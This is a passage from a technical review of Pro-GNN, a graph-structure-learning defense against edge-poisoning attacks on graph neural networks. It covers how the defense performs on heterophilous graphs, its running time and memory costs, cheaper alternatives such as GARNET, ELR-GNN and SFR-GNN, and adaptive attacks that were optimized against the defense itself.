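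In the joint version, the labels influence the graph and the GCN trains while the graph is still changing, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A version with the same alternating schedule but no label signal in the graph update would separate them. The single-penalty experiment comes close to this test. Its version with only the nuclear norm had no label signal in the graph update and still ranked second. STABLE and SUBLIME also learn the graph without labels and get strong results.

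### The learned edge weights

Jin and colleagues plotted the weights in $S$ separately for genuine edges and for edges that Metattack had added. On Pubmed and Polblogs, Pro-GNN gave the added edges lower weights.

The distance and sparsity terms cannot have started the difference. Polblogs has no features, so only the nuclear norm and the classifier's loss could have started it there. Polblogs is also dense, which suits the nuclear norm. On Pubmed, the feature term could contribute too, but it is probably not needed for the separation, since removing it hardly affects accuracy. The plot leaves out Cora, whose small neighborhoods are harder for the nuclear norm to handle.

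Pro-GNN lowers the weight of edges that join separate communities or dissimilar nodes. Metattack's edges usually do both, but Pro-GNN has no direct information about which edges are false. It would also lower the weight of a genuine citation between distant fields, and a false edge between two similar papers with many shared neighbors would keep about as much weight as a genuine one. The plot is therefore evidence only about Metattack on two graphs, and an attack that adds a different kind of edge could produce a different plot.

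### Graphs where linked nodes differ

Heterophilous graphs test whether the priors also remove genuine edges, because many of those edges resemble the ones Pro-GNN is designed to remove. Deng and colleagues used two networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which only 23% and 22% of links join pages of the same class. With five classes, random links would give about 20%.

The classifier was GPRGNN, which can learn to subtract neighbors' features as well as add them. The table gives accuracy on the clean graph and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

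| Defense | Chameleon, clean | Chameleon, 20% | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 53.2 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| Truncated SVD | 47.3 | 45.1 | 31.4 | 23.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 48.4 | 46.7 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| GARNET | 61.1 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

On Chameleon, the attack lowers Pro-GNN's accuracy by less than 2 points and the undefended network's by 8. But on the clean graph, Pro-GNN is already 13 points less accurate than the undefended network, so it is still less accurate after the attack.

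Deng and colleagues attribute Pro-GNN's loss of accuracy on clean Chameleon to its assumption that linked nodes are similar. The feature term penalizes links between dissimilar pages, and GPRGNN may need those links. However, truncated SVD uses no features and loses slightly more accuracy, so the low-rank prior alone could account for most of Pro-GNN's loss. Deng and colleagues attribute the SVD's failure to negative edge weights, which interfere with GPRGNN. That explanation cannot apply to Pro-GNN, which sets negative weights to zero.

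Heterophily and low rank are compatible in principle. If a graph has two classes and every node links to all nodes in the other class and none in its own, the graph is completely heterophilous, yet its adjacency matrix has rank 2. Truncation more likely hurts on Chameleon because the smaller singular values carry information that the classifier needs. The loss also depends on the classifier. With H2GCN, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbors' features, the same truncation lowered accuracy on clean Chameleon by 7 points instead of 14.

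Aslan and colleagues tested both kinds of cleaning on Chameleon with a GCN. On the clean graph, the SVD lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 47.8%, and Jaccard pruning lowered it to 54.5%. Both priors can therefore reduce accuracy, low rank more so. None of these experiments removed one penalty at a time from Pro-GNN, so how much each penalty contributes to the harm is an inference.

Their results for Pro-GNN disagree with Deng and colleagues' on Chameleon, where it scored 66.5% on the clean graph and beat the GCN under Metattack, 54.9% to 51.5%. Weak penalties would explain the small loss on the clean graph and the failed rerun on Cora, but not the results on Squirrel, where Pro-GNN lost 10 points on the clean graph and 13 under attack.

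Li and colleagues tested four other heterophilous graphs, none of them attacked. Three represent university websites, and the fourth, Actor, links actors who appear together. They also replaced the real graph with one that links nodes with similar features and ran Pro-GNN on it.

| Graph | Same-class links | GCN | Pro-GNN | Pro-GNN, feature graph | Graph-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 12% | 47.8 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
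| Texas | 6% | 57.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Wisconsin | 18% | 57.5 | 62.5 | 72.9 | 84.7 |
| Actor | 22% | 30.0 | 22.4 | 31.6 | 35.5 |

Pro-GNN beats the GCN on two graphs and loses on the other two, but it does better on all four without the real links as input. The distance term contributes to this because it keeps $S$ close to a graph that the GCN cannot use well.

### Why the priors suit Cora

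Zhu and colleagues analyzed how a single edge change affects a simplified two-layer network with fixed parameters. They proved that on a homophilous graph, a change can hurt the target's prediction only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, by adding a link between classes or deleting one within a class. Feature smoothness can detect this kind of change as long as features reflect classes.

On a heterophilous graph, whether harmful changes increase or reduce heterophily depends on how many links the two nodes have. Suppose there are five classes and the target has ten links. If the other node has six links or fewer, the harmful changes increase heterophily. If it has 20, and fewer than about 8% of links join nodes of the same class, the harmful changes reduce heterophily, for example by adding a link within a class. A defense that favors similar neighbors would then favor the attacker's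 edge.

Zhu and colleagues used one-edge Nettack attacks to test whether effective attacks increase heterophily. All 424 effective attacks on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed did. On Snap, a patent network where 87% of genuine links join different classes, only 65% of effective attacks did, so a class difference between two linked nodes in Snap is weak evidence that the edge is false.

Pro-GNN still reduced the damage on Snap. When Nettack could change as many edges as the target had links, the GCN classified 2.2% of the targets correctly and Pro-GNN 17.8%. The graph-free baseline classified 30.0% correctly, so discarding the edges would again have been better.

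### Structure learners for heterophilous graphs

GARNET has no feature-smoothness penalty, and its rebuilt graphs have about the same share of same-class links as the clean graphs: 25% on Chameleon and 26% on Squirrel.

Xie, Kang and Chen (2024) designed a learner specifically for such graphs in *Robust Graph Structure Learning under Heterophily*. They first apply a high-pass filter, which emphasizes how each node differs from its neighbors. They then learn a graph from the filtered features, using a norm that adapts to different levels of noise, and refine it with a further penalty. They test the method on clustering and classification on heterophilous graphs.

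*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes LHS, which looks for hidden homophilous structure instead. LHS represents nodes in terms of one another to infer new links, then refines those links by contrastive learning, which trains a model to produce similar representations for two views of the data. A third approach, described in *Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Graphs with Heterophily* (2026), keeps both kinds of link. It trains an edge classifier to split the graph into a homophilous and a heterophilous part, then processes each with a different filter.

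These designs reflect disagreement about whether a learner should make the graph more homophilous. Li and colleagues attribute structure learners' gains on heterophilous graphs to higher homophily. Zhou and colleagues found that the homophily of learned graphs had a significant positive correlation with accuracy on only two datasets, BlogCatalog and Flickr. They suggest that classifiers can exploit some heterophilous patterns, and that forcing links between similar nodes can destroy those patterns without making the graph homophilous enough to compensate.

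## Running time and memory

Pro-GNN stores a weight for every pair of nodes and decomposes the full matrix of weights at every graph update, while an ordinary GCN processes only the links that exist. As a result, Pro-GNN can take many hours on Cora to do a job that takes a GCN about a minute. On graphs with more than about 20,000 nodes, Pro-GNN often cannot run.

### How the cost grows

For a graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $d$ features per node, the first layer of a GCN with $h$ hidden units multiplies the features by the learned parameters, which takes about $ndh$ multiplications. It then sums the resulting vectors over each node's neighbors, which takes another $(2m+n)h$, because each edge counts in both directions and each node has a self-link. For a fixed number of features, both counts grow in proportion to the size of the graph.

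In Pro-GNN, any of the $n^2$ entries of $S$ can be nonzero, so adding up neighbors takes $n^2h$ multiplications. The feature-smoothness term multiplies an $n\times n$ Laplacian by the feature matrix, which takes $n^2d$. The singular value decomposition takes several times $n^3$. With $h=16$, the approximate counts are:

| Step | Multiplications | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features times parameters | $ndh$ | 57 million | 158 million |
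| Adding up neighbors, ordinary GCN | $(2m+n)h$ | 0.2 million | 1.7 million |
| Adding up neighbors, dense $S$ | $n^2h$ | 99 million | 6.2 billion |
| Feature smoothness | $n^2d$ | 8.8 billion | 194 billion |
| Singular value decomposition | at least $n^3$ | 15 billion | 7.7 trillion |

Pubmed has eight times as many nodes as Cora. Moving from Cora to Pubmed roughly triples the work for an ordinary GCN but increases the work for the decomposition 500-fold. On Cora, the feature term takes almost as much work as the decomposition by this count, but graphics cards multiply matrices much more efficiently than they decompose them.

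Aslan and colleagues give Pro-GNN's total running time as $O(T(n^3+Kmn))$ for $T$ iterations and $K$ layers, and conclude that cubic-time methods become impractical on graphs with more than about 10,000 nodes.

### Memory for the learned graph

A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so one copy of $S$ takes $4n^2$ bytes. The table includes three graphs from newer benchmarks: Questions, the citation network ogbn-arxiv and the product network ogbn-products.

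| Graph | Nodes | One copy of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 25 MB |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 108 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB |
| Questions | 48,921 | 9.6 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB |

Training needs five more matrices of the same size as $S$: the gradient, the momentum, a dense copy of $A$ for the distance term and the two sets of singular vectors. For Pubmed, these six matrices take 9.3 GB, whereas a plain list of the edges takes one or two megabytes. The GCN's normalized version of $S$ and the working space for the decomposition need additional memory. Pubmed is therefore close to the limit of a GPU with 11 or 16 GB, and the six matrices for ogbn-arxiv would take about 690 GB.

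### Measured running times

*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* gives the most detailed timings, comparing its method, ELR-GNN, with two older low-rank defenses. Each method trained for 1,000 epochs on an RTX 2080 Ti after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Truncated SVD | ELR-GNN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 22 seconds | 52 seconds | 2.1 hours |
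| Citeseer | 2,110 | 62 seconds | 89 seconds | 12.2 hours |
| Cora | 2,485 | 65 seconds | 119 seconds | 18.6 hours |

Pro-GNN's running times fit the cubic formula well. Cora has 2.03 times as many nodes as Polblogs, so by the formula Pro-GNN should take 8.4 times as long on Cora, and it took 8.8 times as long.

Aslan and colleagues needed almost two days to produce their Pro-GNN results on Squirrel with a 16 GB RTX 5000. Scaling up from the time on Cora, a single run of 1,000 epochs would take about a week, so they probably trained for fewer epochs or had a faster implementation.

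*SFR-GNN* (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for Pro-GNN on Cora, 4.21 milliseconds per epoch on an NVIDIA L20. The 18.6-hour run works out to 67 seconds per epoch, about 16,000 times as long. Better hardware cannot explain that gap. In the paper's comparison, Pro-GNN is also more than twice as fast as SimP-GCN, which has no repeated decomposition. The 4.21 milliseconds may cover only the classifier's training steps, not the graph updates, but this is a guess, and it does not easily fit the paper's Pubmed figure of over 1,000 milliseconds.

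Ai and colleagues also count hyperparameters as a drawback, because each one multiplies the number of training runs needed for tuning. Trying only three values of each of Pro-GNN's four penalty weights takes 81 runs, or about nine weeks at 18.6 hours per run, for one version of Cora. This may be why researchers reuse published settings instead of tuning their own.

### Why results on Pubmed conflict

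Jin and colleagues reported results for Pubmed in 2020, but later researchers disagree about whether Pro-GNN can run on it.

| Test | Classifier | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GCN | RTX 2080 Ti (11 GB) and RTX A6000 (48 GB) | Ran with a truncated decomposition |
| Deng and colleagues | GPRGNN | Same | Out of memory |
| Li and colleagues | GCN | RTX 3090 and A100 | Out of memory |
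| Zhou and colleagues | GCN | A800 in the efficiency tests | Ran |
| Aslan and colleagues | GCN | RTX 5000 (16 GB) | Out of memory |
| Ai and colleagues | GCN | L20 (48 GB) | Ran, at over 1,000 ms per epoch |

The classifier affects memory use because GPRGNN averages over neighbors many more times than a two-layer GCN, and training has to keep the intermediate results. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the truncated SVD defense also ran on Pubmed with a GCN but ran out of memory with GPRGNN.

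The RTX 5000 probably failed because it has too little memory, since the six copies of $S$ already take up more than half of it. The failure in the tests by Li and colleagues is harder to explain, because an RTX 3090 has 24 GB and an A100 has at least 40 GB. Their implementation may keep more temporary copies.

Running time can be a problem even when there is enough memory. Deng and colleagues estimated that ten runs on Pubmed with the full decomposition would take 30 days. Pro-GNN's developers suggested the truncated decomposition.

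Zhou and colleagues tested Pro-GNN with a 24-hour cap. It ran on Roman-empire, a graph with 22,662 nodes, but failed on Amazon-ratings, which has 24,492. Amazon-ratings needs 17% more memory and 26% more time per decomposition than Roman-empire.

### Larger graphs

Other structure learners have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues measured running time and peak memory for the methods in their benchmark and found that some needed orders of magnitude more than an ordinary graph neural network. Only four of the thirteen structure learners could handle the Questions dataset, and none of the four outperformed the GCN on it.

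In Li and colleagues' benchmark, only two structure learners ran on ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes. SUBLIME scored 71.8%, one point above the GCN. NodeFormer, which learns its links together with the classifier, scored 55.4%, about the same as a graph-free classifier. The test used an unpoisoned graph, so it shows that joint learning can run at this size but not whether it is robust to attack.

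### Cheaper ways to learn the graph

A truncated decomposition computes only the $r$ largest singular values. For a dense matrix this takes on the order of $rn^2$ operations, about 400 times fewer than $n^3$ for Pubmed with $r=50$. But it also replaces the defense's gradual penalty with a fixed limit on rank, because truncation immediately sets every singular value after the $r$-th to zero.

Repeating the truncated SVD during training had no clear benefit in Deng and colleagues' Metattack tests on Pubmed, and Pro-GNN with repeated truncation scored slightly below a single truncated SVD. Truncation also leaves $S$ dense, so storing it takes as much memory as before.

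Updating the graph less often saves time in direct proportion. Jin and colleagues already allow for this, since Pro-GNN trains the classifier for $\tau$ steps between graph updates. However, the penalties need many passes to take effect. With only the nuclear norm and the distance term, and without momentum, a large singular value has fallen after $k$ passes by

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(1-(1-2\eta)^k\right).$$

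At $\eta=0.01$, 90% of the reduction takes about 114 passes. With fewer passes, the graph stays closer to the poisoned one unless the defender takes larger, cruder steps. Raising $\tau$ also gives the classifier more time to adapt to false edges before the penalties weaken them.

Another option is to learn weights only for existing edges, as Wu and colleagues did in their trial on a single node. On Pubmed, this reduces the number of weights from 389 million to 44,338. The defense can no longer restore genuine links that the attacker deleted, but this matters little against attacks that mostly add edges.

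The low-rank penalty is a bigger obstacle to keeping the matrix sparse. Shrinking the singular values of a sparse matrix creates weak links between unlinked nodes, as in the six-node example. If the defense deletes those links after each pass, it partly undoes the shrinkage. Restricting the weights to existing edges therefore works better with the feature-smoothness penalty than with the nuclear norm.

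A defense can also start by choosing a limited set of candidate edges. GARNET takes them from a nearest-neighbor graph, which has at most about a million candidates on Pubmed, and does not use joint learning. Deng and colleagues found it up to 14.7 times faster than earlier defenses on small graphs. GARNET took 40 minutes on ogbn-arxiv and 4 hours on ogbn-products, while GNNGuard took more than 2 hours and 11 hours, respectively.

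GARNET also defended these large graphs well against a transferred attack. After GR-BCD changed 25% of the edges in ogbn-arxiv, the GCN scored 45.2%, GNNGuard 47.5% and GARNET 61.3%. Of the three, only GARNET beat Li and colleagues' classifier, which ignores the citations and scored 55.2% on the same dataset.

### Low-rank factors

ELR-GNN avoids repeated decompositions by building the low rank into the graph. It computes the $r$ largest singular values of $A$ once and places them in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_r$, with the matching singular vectors in $U_r$. The learned graph is

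$$S=\Lambda\Lambda^\top,\qquad \Lambda=U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}.$$

Training then adjusts $U_r$ together with the classifier and keeps $\Sigma_r$ fixed. With $r=50$, Cora would need about 124,000 graph parameters instead of 6.2 million. ELR-GNN deletes entries of $S$ below a threshold, normalizes the result and penalizes its distance from $A$. It has no feature-smoothness term.

On Cora this was about 560 times faster than Pro-GNN. GARNET's speed-up was much smaller, at 14.7 times, perhaps because Deng and colleagues' timings include training the slower GPRGNN and because they describe Pro-GNN as using a truncated decomposition in each epoch.

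| Edges changed | Cora, Pro-GNN | Cora, ELR-GNN | Polblogs, Pro-GNN-fs | Polblogs, ELR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.9 | 80.7 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| 5% | 82.2 | 80.5 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| 15% | 76.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 69.7 | 76.7 | 63.1 | 76.7 |

ELR-GNN scores about two points lower than Pro-GNN on clean Cora and seven points higher under the heaviest attack. The Pro-GNN scores are copied from the original experiments, so the two methods were not run side by side.

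Keeping $\Sigma_r$ fixed assumes that the attack does not change the large singular values. If it does, ELR-GNN cannot correct them directly. ELR-GNN also depends heavily on its starting point. When it was initialized with random vectors instead of the singular vectors, accuracy on Polblogs fell to about 50% at every attack rate except 15%.

The factorization is also mathematically flawed, because a matrix of the form $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, but every graph with edges and no self-links has some. For a graph of two linked nodes, the formula with $r=2$ gives the identity matrix, which replaces the link with a self-link on each node. The error is smaller when the largest eigenvalues are positive, as they tend to be in graphs with large communities.

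ELR-GNN may not save as much memory as time. Computing every entry of $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ before deleting the small ones requires storing $n^2$ numbers, unless the code works through the matrix in blocks. The experiments show a large speed-up, but only on small graphs, the largest of which was Cora.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) introduced a related method, LRGNN, in *Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information*. LRGNN splits the adjacency matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. It minimizes the rank of the first and suppresses the second, which should contain the false edges but can also contain genuine edges that don't fit the low-rank pattern. They also developed a sparse variant to save memory, and report robustness comparable to the best methods of the time with much less computation, with the greatest advantage on large graphs.

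### Defending without learning a graph

SFR-GNN drops structure learning. Ai and colleagues first train a GCN on the features alone, with the identity matrix in place of the graph, and then continue training it on the poisoned graph. They reason that the attacker chose the false edges to do damage in combination with the original features, so the edges should do less harm to a network that has already learned from the features alone.

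During this second stage, SFR-GNN also runs the network on altered features. It replaces each training node's features with the average features of randomly chosen training nodes from other classes, sampling as many nodes as the original node has links. A contrastive loss then pulls the outputs for the real and altered features together, which is meant to make the network less dependent on the combination of original features and poisoned graph that the attacker exploited. However, the network still trains on that combination.

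SFR-GNN took 1.11 milliseconds per epoch on Cora and 3.61 on Pubmed. Across the three citation graphs, it was 24% to 162% faster than the next-fastest defense. It also has no penalty weights to tune. With 20% of edges changed by Metattack, it scored 81.1% on Cora, compared with 73.3% for Pro-GNN. On Pubmed it scored 84.5% against Pro-GNN's 87.2%, which is almost the same as the graph-free baseline.

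SFR-GNN's contrastive loss compares all pairs of training nodes, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number. Ai and colleagues removed this loss to run SFR-GNN on ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products. This version took less time per epoch on average than an ordinary GCN, because the first stage ignores the edges.

On ogbn-arxiv, it was more accurate than the GCN under PRBCD, a scalable attack related to GR-BCD. With 1% of edges changed, it scored 58.8% and the GCN scored 54.8%. With 10% changed, they scored 41.5% and 29.5%, both well below the 55.2% of Li and colleagues' graph-free classifier.

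## Attacks optimized against the whole defense

In most of the tests so far, the attacker designed the attack against an undefended GCN, and Pro-GNN then trained on the poisoned graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN and six other popular defenses directly. Under these attacks, Pro-GNN was no more robust on Cora than an ordinary GCN with well-chosen hyperparameters.

Research on image classifiers had gone through a similar correction a few years earlier, when researchers began designing attacks for each defense. Until then, most image defenses had faced only weak, fixed attacks. One study that did this broke seven of nine defenses. All seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker but leave the underlying weakness in place. Pro-GNN's nuclear norm raises a similar concern.

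### Seven defenses, chosen before the experiments

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses by how they work and picked seven to cover the main approaches, favoring highly cited methods with public code. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they could not pick the defenses that turned out to be easiest to break.

In the study, Pro-GNN represents methods that use the labels to improve the graph. The study also includes Jaccard pruning, the truncated SVD, RGCN, GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the node features and penalizes inconsistent predictions. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbors with something closer to a median, which limits the influence of outliers.

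The experiments used Citeseer and a graph the researchers call Cora ML. Their appendix lists 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges for Cora ML, the same size as the Cora graph in Pro-GNN's original tests rather than the larger Cora-ML that Zügner and Günnemann attacked. The researchers used five random splits, each with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

Each defense faced global and local attacks, both as poisoning and as evasion. Global attacks tried to lower accuracy on the whole test set by changing up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 individual nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 edges, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target node had edges.

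Many of the defenses did poorly with their published hyperparameters, so to judge them fairly, the researchers looked for settings that improved robustness to the new attacks while keeping accuracy on the clean graph constant. This gave the defenses an advantage, since a real defender would not know the attack in advance. The researchers tuned the GCN in the same way, which gave it 64 hidden units instead of 16 and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Pro-GNN therefore faced a stronger baseline than in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, who had left the GCN at its default settings.

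### The area above the graph-free baseline

For each budget $b$, Mujkanovic and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved. This gives a curve $c(b)$ that falls as the budget grows. Their score for global attacks is the area between this curve and the accuracy $a$ of the graph-free baseline:

$$\text{score}\ \propto\ \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve reaches the baseline. They scale the area so that 0 corresponds to the baseline and 1 to perfect accuracy. Anything beyond $b_0$ is ignored, because discarding all the edges would then work better than the defense. For local attacks, they use the ordinary area under the curve, since these attacks eventually succeed on almost every target.

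If accuracy falls in a straight line, a model that starts $h$ points above the baseline and loses $s$ points for each 1% of edges changed has an area of $h^2/(2s)$. With $h=20$ and $s=4$, it reaches the baseline at a 5% perturbation rate and has an area of 50. For a model with the same starting accuracy, a 40% lower score means accuracy falls about 1.7 times as fast.

The square also gives a lot of weight to accuracy on the clean graph. A 10% larger lead over the baseline raises the score by 21% even if the attack does damage at the same rate. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the models with the highest clean accuracy also had the highest scores, but part of that relationship comes from how the score is calculated.

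### Differentiating through training

In a poisoning attack, each changed edge also affects what the model learns. If $\theta_T(A)$ denotes the parameters after $T$ training steps on the graph $A$, the gradient of the attacker's loss has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

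The first part is the direct effect of the edges on the predictions, and the second is their effect through training. To compute the second part, the attacker unrolls the training, which means recording all $T$ steps and applying the chain rule backward through them. Metattack does this for a simplified GCN and flips one edge at a time.

Mujkanovic and colleagues use the same kind of gradient in a new attack, Meta-PGD. It stores fractional changes to the clean graph $A_0$ in a matrix $P$ and repeats the step

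$$P\leftarrow P+\alpha\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta_T(A_0+P)}(A_0+P,X)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, it moves $P$ to the nearest matrix that respects the budget. At the end, it treats the size of each change as the probability of flipping that edge, draws 100 graphs that fit the budget and keeps the most harmful one. Meta-PGD can reverse its early choices, whereas Metattack commits to each flip as it goes. It was slightly more successful overall, though not in every case.

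The choice of loss also matters. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an attack can waste its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because making those predictions worse still raises the loss. The researchers got better results from losses based on the margin $m_i$, the highest wrong-class score for node $i$ minus the score of its true class. One of these averages $\tanh(m_i)$ over the target nodes. Since $\tanh$ levels off, the attack gains little from pushing a node further once the model misclassifies it by a wide margin.

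For Pro-GNN, the unrolled training has to include the learned graph $S$. A changed edge affects the starting value of $S$ and the distance term that pulls $S$ back toward $A$. It also affects the GCN's parameters through $S$. The attacker has to follow these effects through every graph update.

### What made Pro-GNN hard to attack

The researchers took about half an hour to develop a first version of an attack that broke Jaccard pruning, and about three days to break the truncated SVD. They give no comparable figure for Pro-GNN but say that breaking it took engineering and tinkering.

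The first attempt at poisoning reused an evasion attack to save computation. The attack was computed against a Pro-GNN trained on the clean graph, and a new Pro-GNN was then trained on the altered graph. This worked only if the new model used the same random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, among other things, because the changes had been fitted to the quirks of one trained network. The GCN showed the same effect, but it was particularly strong for the tuned Pro-GNN.

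A real attacker would not know the seed, so the researchers trained several auxiliary models on the clean graph with different seeds and picked one at random for each step of the attack. An edge change then had to harm many versions of Pro-GNN to be kept, and the attack recovered much of its lost strength. Had testing stopped at the first failed transfer, Pro-GNN might have seemed robust.

The nuclear norm adds a lot of computation to the training of every auxiliary model, and it is not differentiable, which complicates unrolling. The researchers therefore left it out when training the auxiliary models and when unrolling the training. They kept it in the final test, so the graphs they produced had to work against the complete defense.

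The optimization also tended to get stuck. The evasion attack sometimes failed to find harmful changes and needed random restarts. Meta-PGD stalled quickly when aimed at Pro-GNN, so the adaptive attack started from a transferred attack, a strong set of changes that Meta-PGD had found against a GCN, and improved it. The attack reportedly needed all of these measures together to succeed.

### What the missing nuclear norm implies

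Mujkanovic and colleagues report that their attack was no weaker when they left the nuclear norm penalty out of the auxiliary models. If the penalty blocked the edges that harm the rest of Pro-GNN, an attack computed without it should have failed against the full defense.

This is surprising because the nuclear norm was the most useful single penalty against Metattack in the ablations. It may help mostly against the kind of edges that Metattack adds. Against the new attacks, it mainly made the attacker's calculation harder, much as obfuscated gradients do in image defenses.

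The researchers did not evaluate Pro-GNN without the nuclear norm penalty, so the penalty may still help somewhat. The unrolled attack might also have been stronger if it had accounted for the penalty, since an attacker could exploit the way the penalty reshapes the graph as well as avoid it.

The result matters for other defenses with non-differentiable steps, such as GARNET's nearest-neighbor search. An attacker could optimize against a version of the defense without that step, then test the attack on the full defense.

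### How much robustness was left

Across all defenses and settings, adaptive attacks lowered scores by an average of 40% compared with transferred attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. The transferred attacks were already somewhat stronger than usual, because the researchers ran several and kept whichever did the most damage to a GCN.

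Individual defenses differ widely from these averages. The table gives their scores under global attacks on Cora, both on graphs perturbed to attack the tuned GCN and on graphs perturbed to attack the defense itself.

| Model tested | Poisoning, made against GCN | Poisoning, made against itself | Evasion, made against GCN | Evasion, made against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
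| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard pruning | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Truncated SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Pro-GNN's score falls by about 29% under poisoning and 22% under evasion, less than the average. But on graphs perturbed to attack the GCN, it led the GCN by only 0.02 under poisoning and 0.06 under evasion, and attacks made against Pro-GNN removed both leads. Poisoning is the more relevant setting because Pro-GNN was designed for it.

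Pro-GNN's lead over the GCN under transferred attacks was smaller in this study than in the original experiments, where it was almost 6 percentage points when Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges. The GCN in this study was better tuned and the attacks on it were stronger, either of which could have reduced the gap. A defender who compared Pro-GNN with a well-tuned GCN would therefore have seen less benefit even without an adaptive attack.

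The truncated SVD did far worse than the others. Changing about 127 edges (2.5%) before training lowered its accuracy to 24%. Soft-Median-GDC was the only defense that clearly beat the GCN, and it did so only under evasion. Under poisoning, no defense scored above 0.13.

Results also varied between graphs. GRAND, for example, was more robust on Citeseer than on Cora. The researchers warn that most defenses have been developed on just these two graphs.

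### Graphs that also harm other defenses

The researchers tested every model on the graphs made to attack every other model. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. The exception was the GCN under poisoning, which scored 0.12 on graphs made to attack it and 0.10 on graphs made to attack Pro-GNN. Under the strongest attack on each, Pro-GNN and the GCN both scored 0.10.

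The poisoned graphs made against Pro-GNN harmed every model in the table more than those made against the GCN. GNNGuard scored 0.15 instead of 0.26, Jaccard pruning 0.14 instead of 0.20, and Soft-Median-GDC 0.12 instead of 0.18. The Pro-GNN graphs harmed GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC as much as the attacks designed for those defenses did. This may be because the changes had to work for many seeds and survive repeated updates to the graph, so they could not depend on the details of one network.

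The attacks on Pro-GNN involved nodes with an average of 2.03 links, about as few as the 1.98 in the attacks on the GCN, and fewer than 1% of the changes were deletions. An attacker can apparently get past Pro-GNN by selecting edges better, without needing a new type of edge.

Under evasion, by contrast, graphs made against the GCN did more damage to five of the six other defenses than graphs made against Pro-GNN did.

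According to the appendix, graphs poisoned to attack Pro-GNN were also a better starting point for attacks on GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC than graphs poisoned to attack the GCN. The poisoned graphs from Pro-GNN and RGCN were the best pair to combine, or nearly the best, against every defense.

Mujkanovic and colleagues released the altered graphs as a test set. Developers can run a new defense on all of them, and if even one removes its advantage, the defense is not robust in the worst case. This takes much less work than designing an attack, but passing the test is weak evidence of robustness. For example, the truncated SVD scored between 0.14 and 0.29 on poisoned graphs made against other models, but 0.02 on graphs made against itself. If it had been a new defense, a developer testing it only on the other graphs would have missed this weakness.

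Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used the test set in *GPROMPTSHIELD* to evaluate a defense that adapts pre-trained graph networks to a new task through small learned changes to the node features. They describe the set as containing 2,700 graphs and chose those made against the truncated SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard pruning. They call these attacks adaptive, but nobody had optimized the graphs against their own method, so for that method the attacks are transferred.

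The selected graphs also make a fairly easy test. In the original poisoning tests, graphs made against the truncated SVD did little harm to other models, which scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on them. The graphs made against GNNGuard were the next weakest. Song and colleagues left out the graphs made against Pro-GNN, which transferred best.

### How firm the results are

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, so comparing Pro-GNN with the GCN means comparing two upper bounds. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the comparison probably favors the defenses, because many researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, while one team developed the attack on Pro-GNN. This is plausible, but the GCN's bound was not tight either, since the graphs made to attack Pro-GNN lowered it further.

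The study limited only the number of edges the attacker could change, while Nettack also avoids noticeable changes to the distribution of node degrees. One could therefore also object that the attacker had too much freedom. The researchers reply that the degree distribution is just one of many ways to compare two graphs and has no clear connection to the correct labels. They also cite Zügner and Günnemann's finding that the constraint has almost no effect on how well an attack works.

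The evidence on structure learning is narrow. Pro-GNN was the only method in the study that learns a graph together with the classifier, and both graphs were small. The researchers also ran one larger test on ogbn-arxiv, which is too large for Pro-GNN. They tested a version of Jaccard pruning adapted to numerical features, which had some advantage over the GCN under a transferred attack but did slightly worse under an adaptive one.

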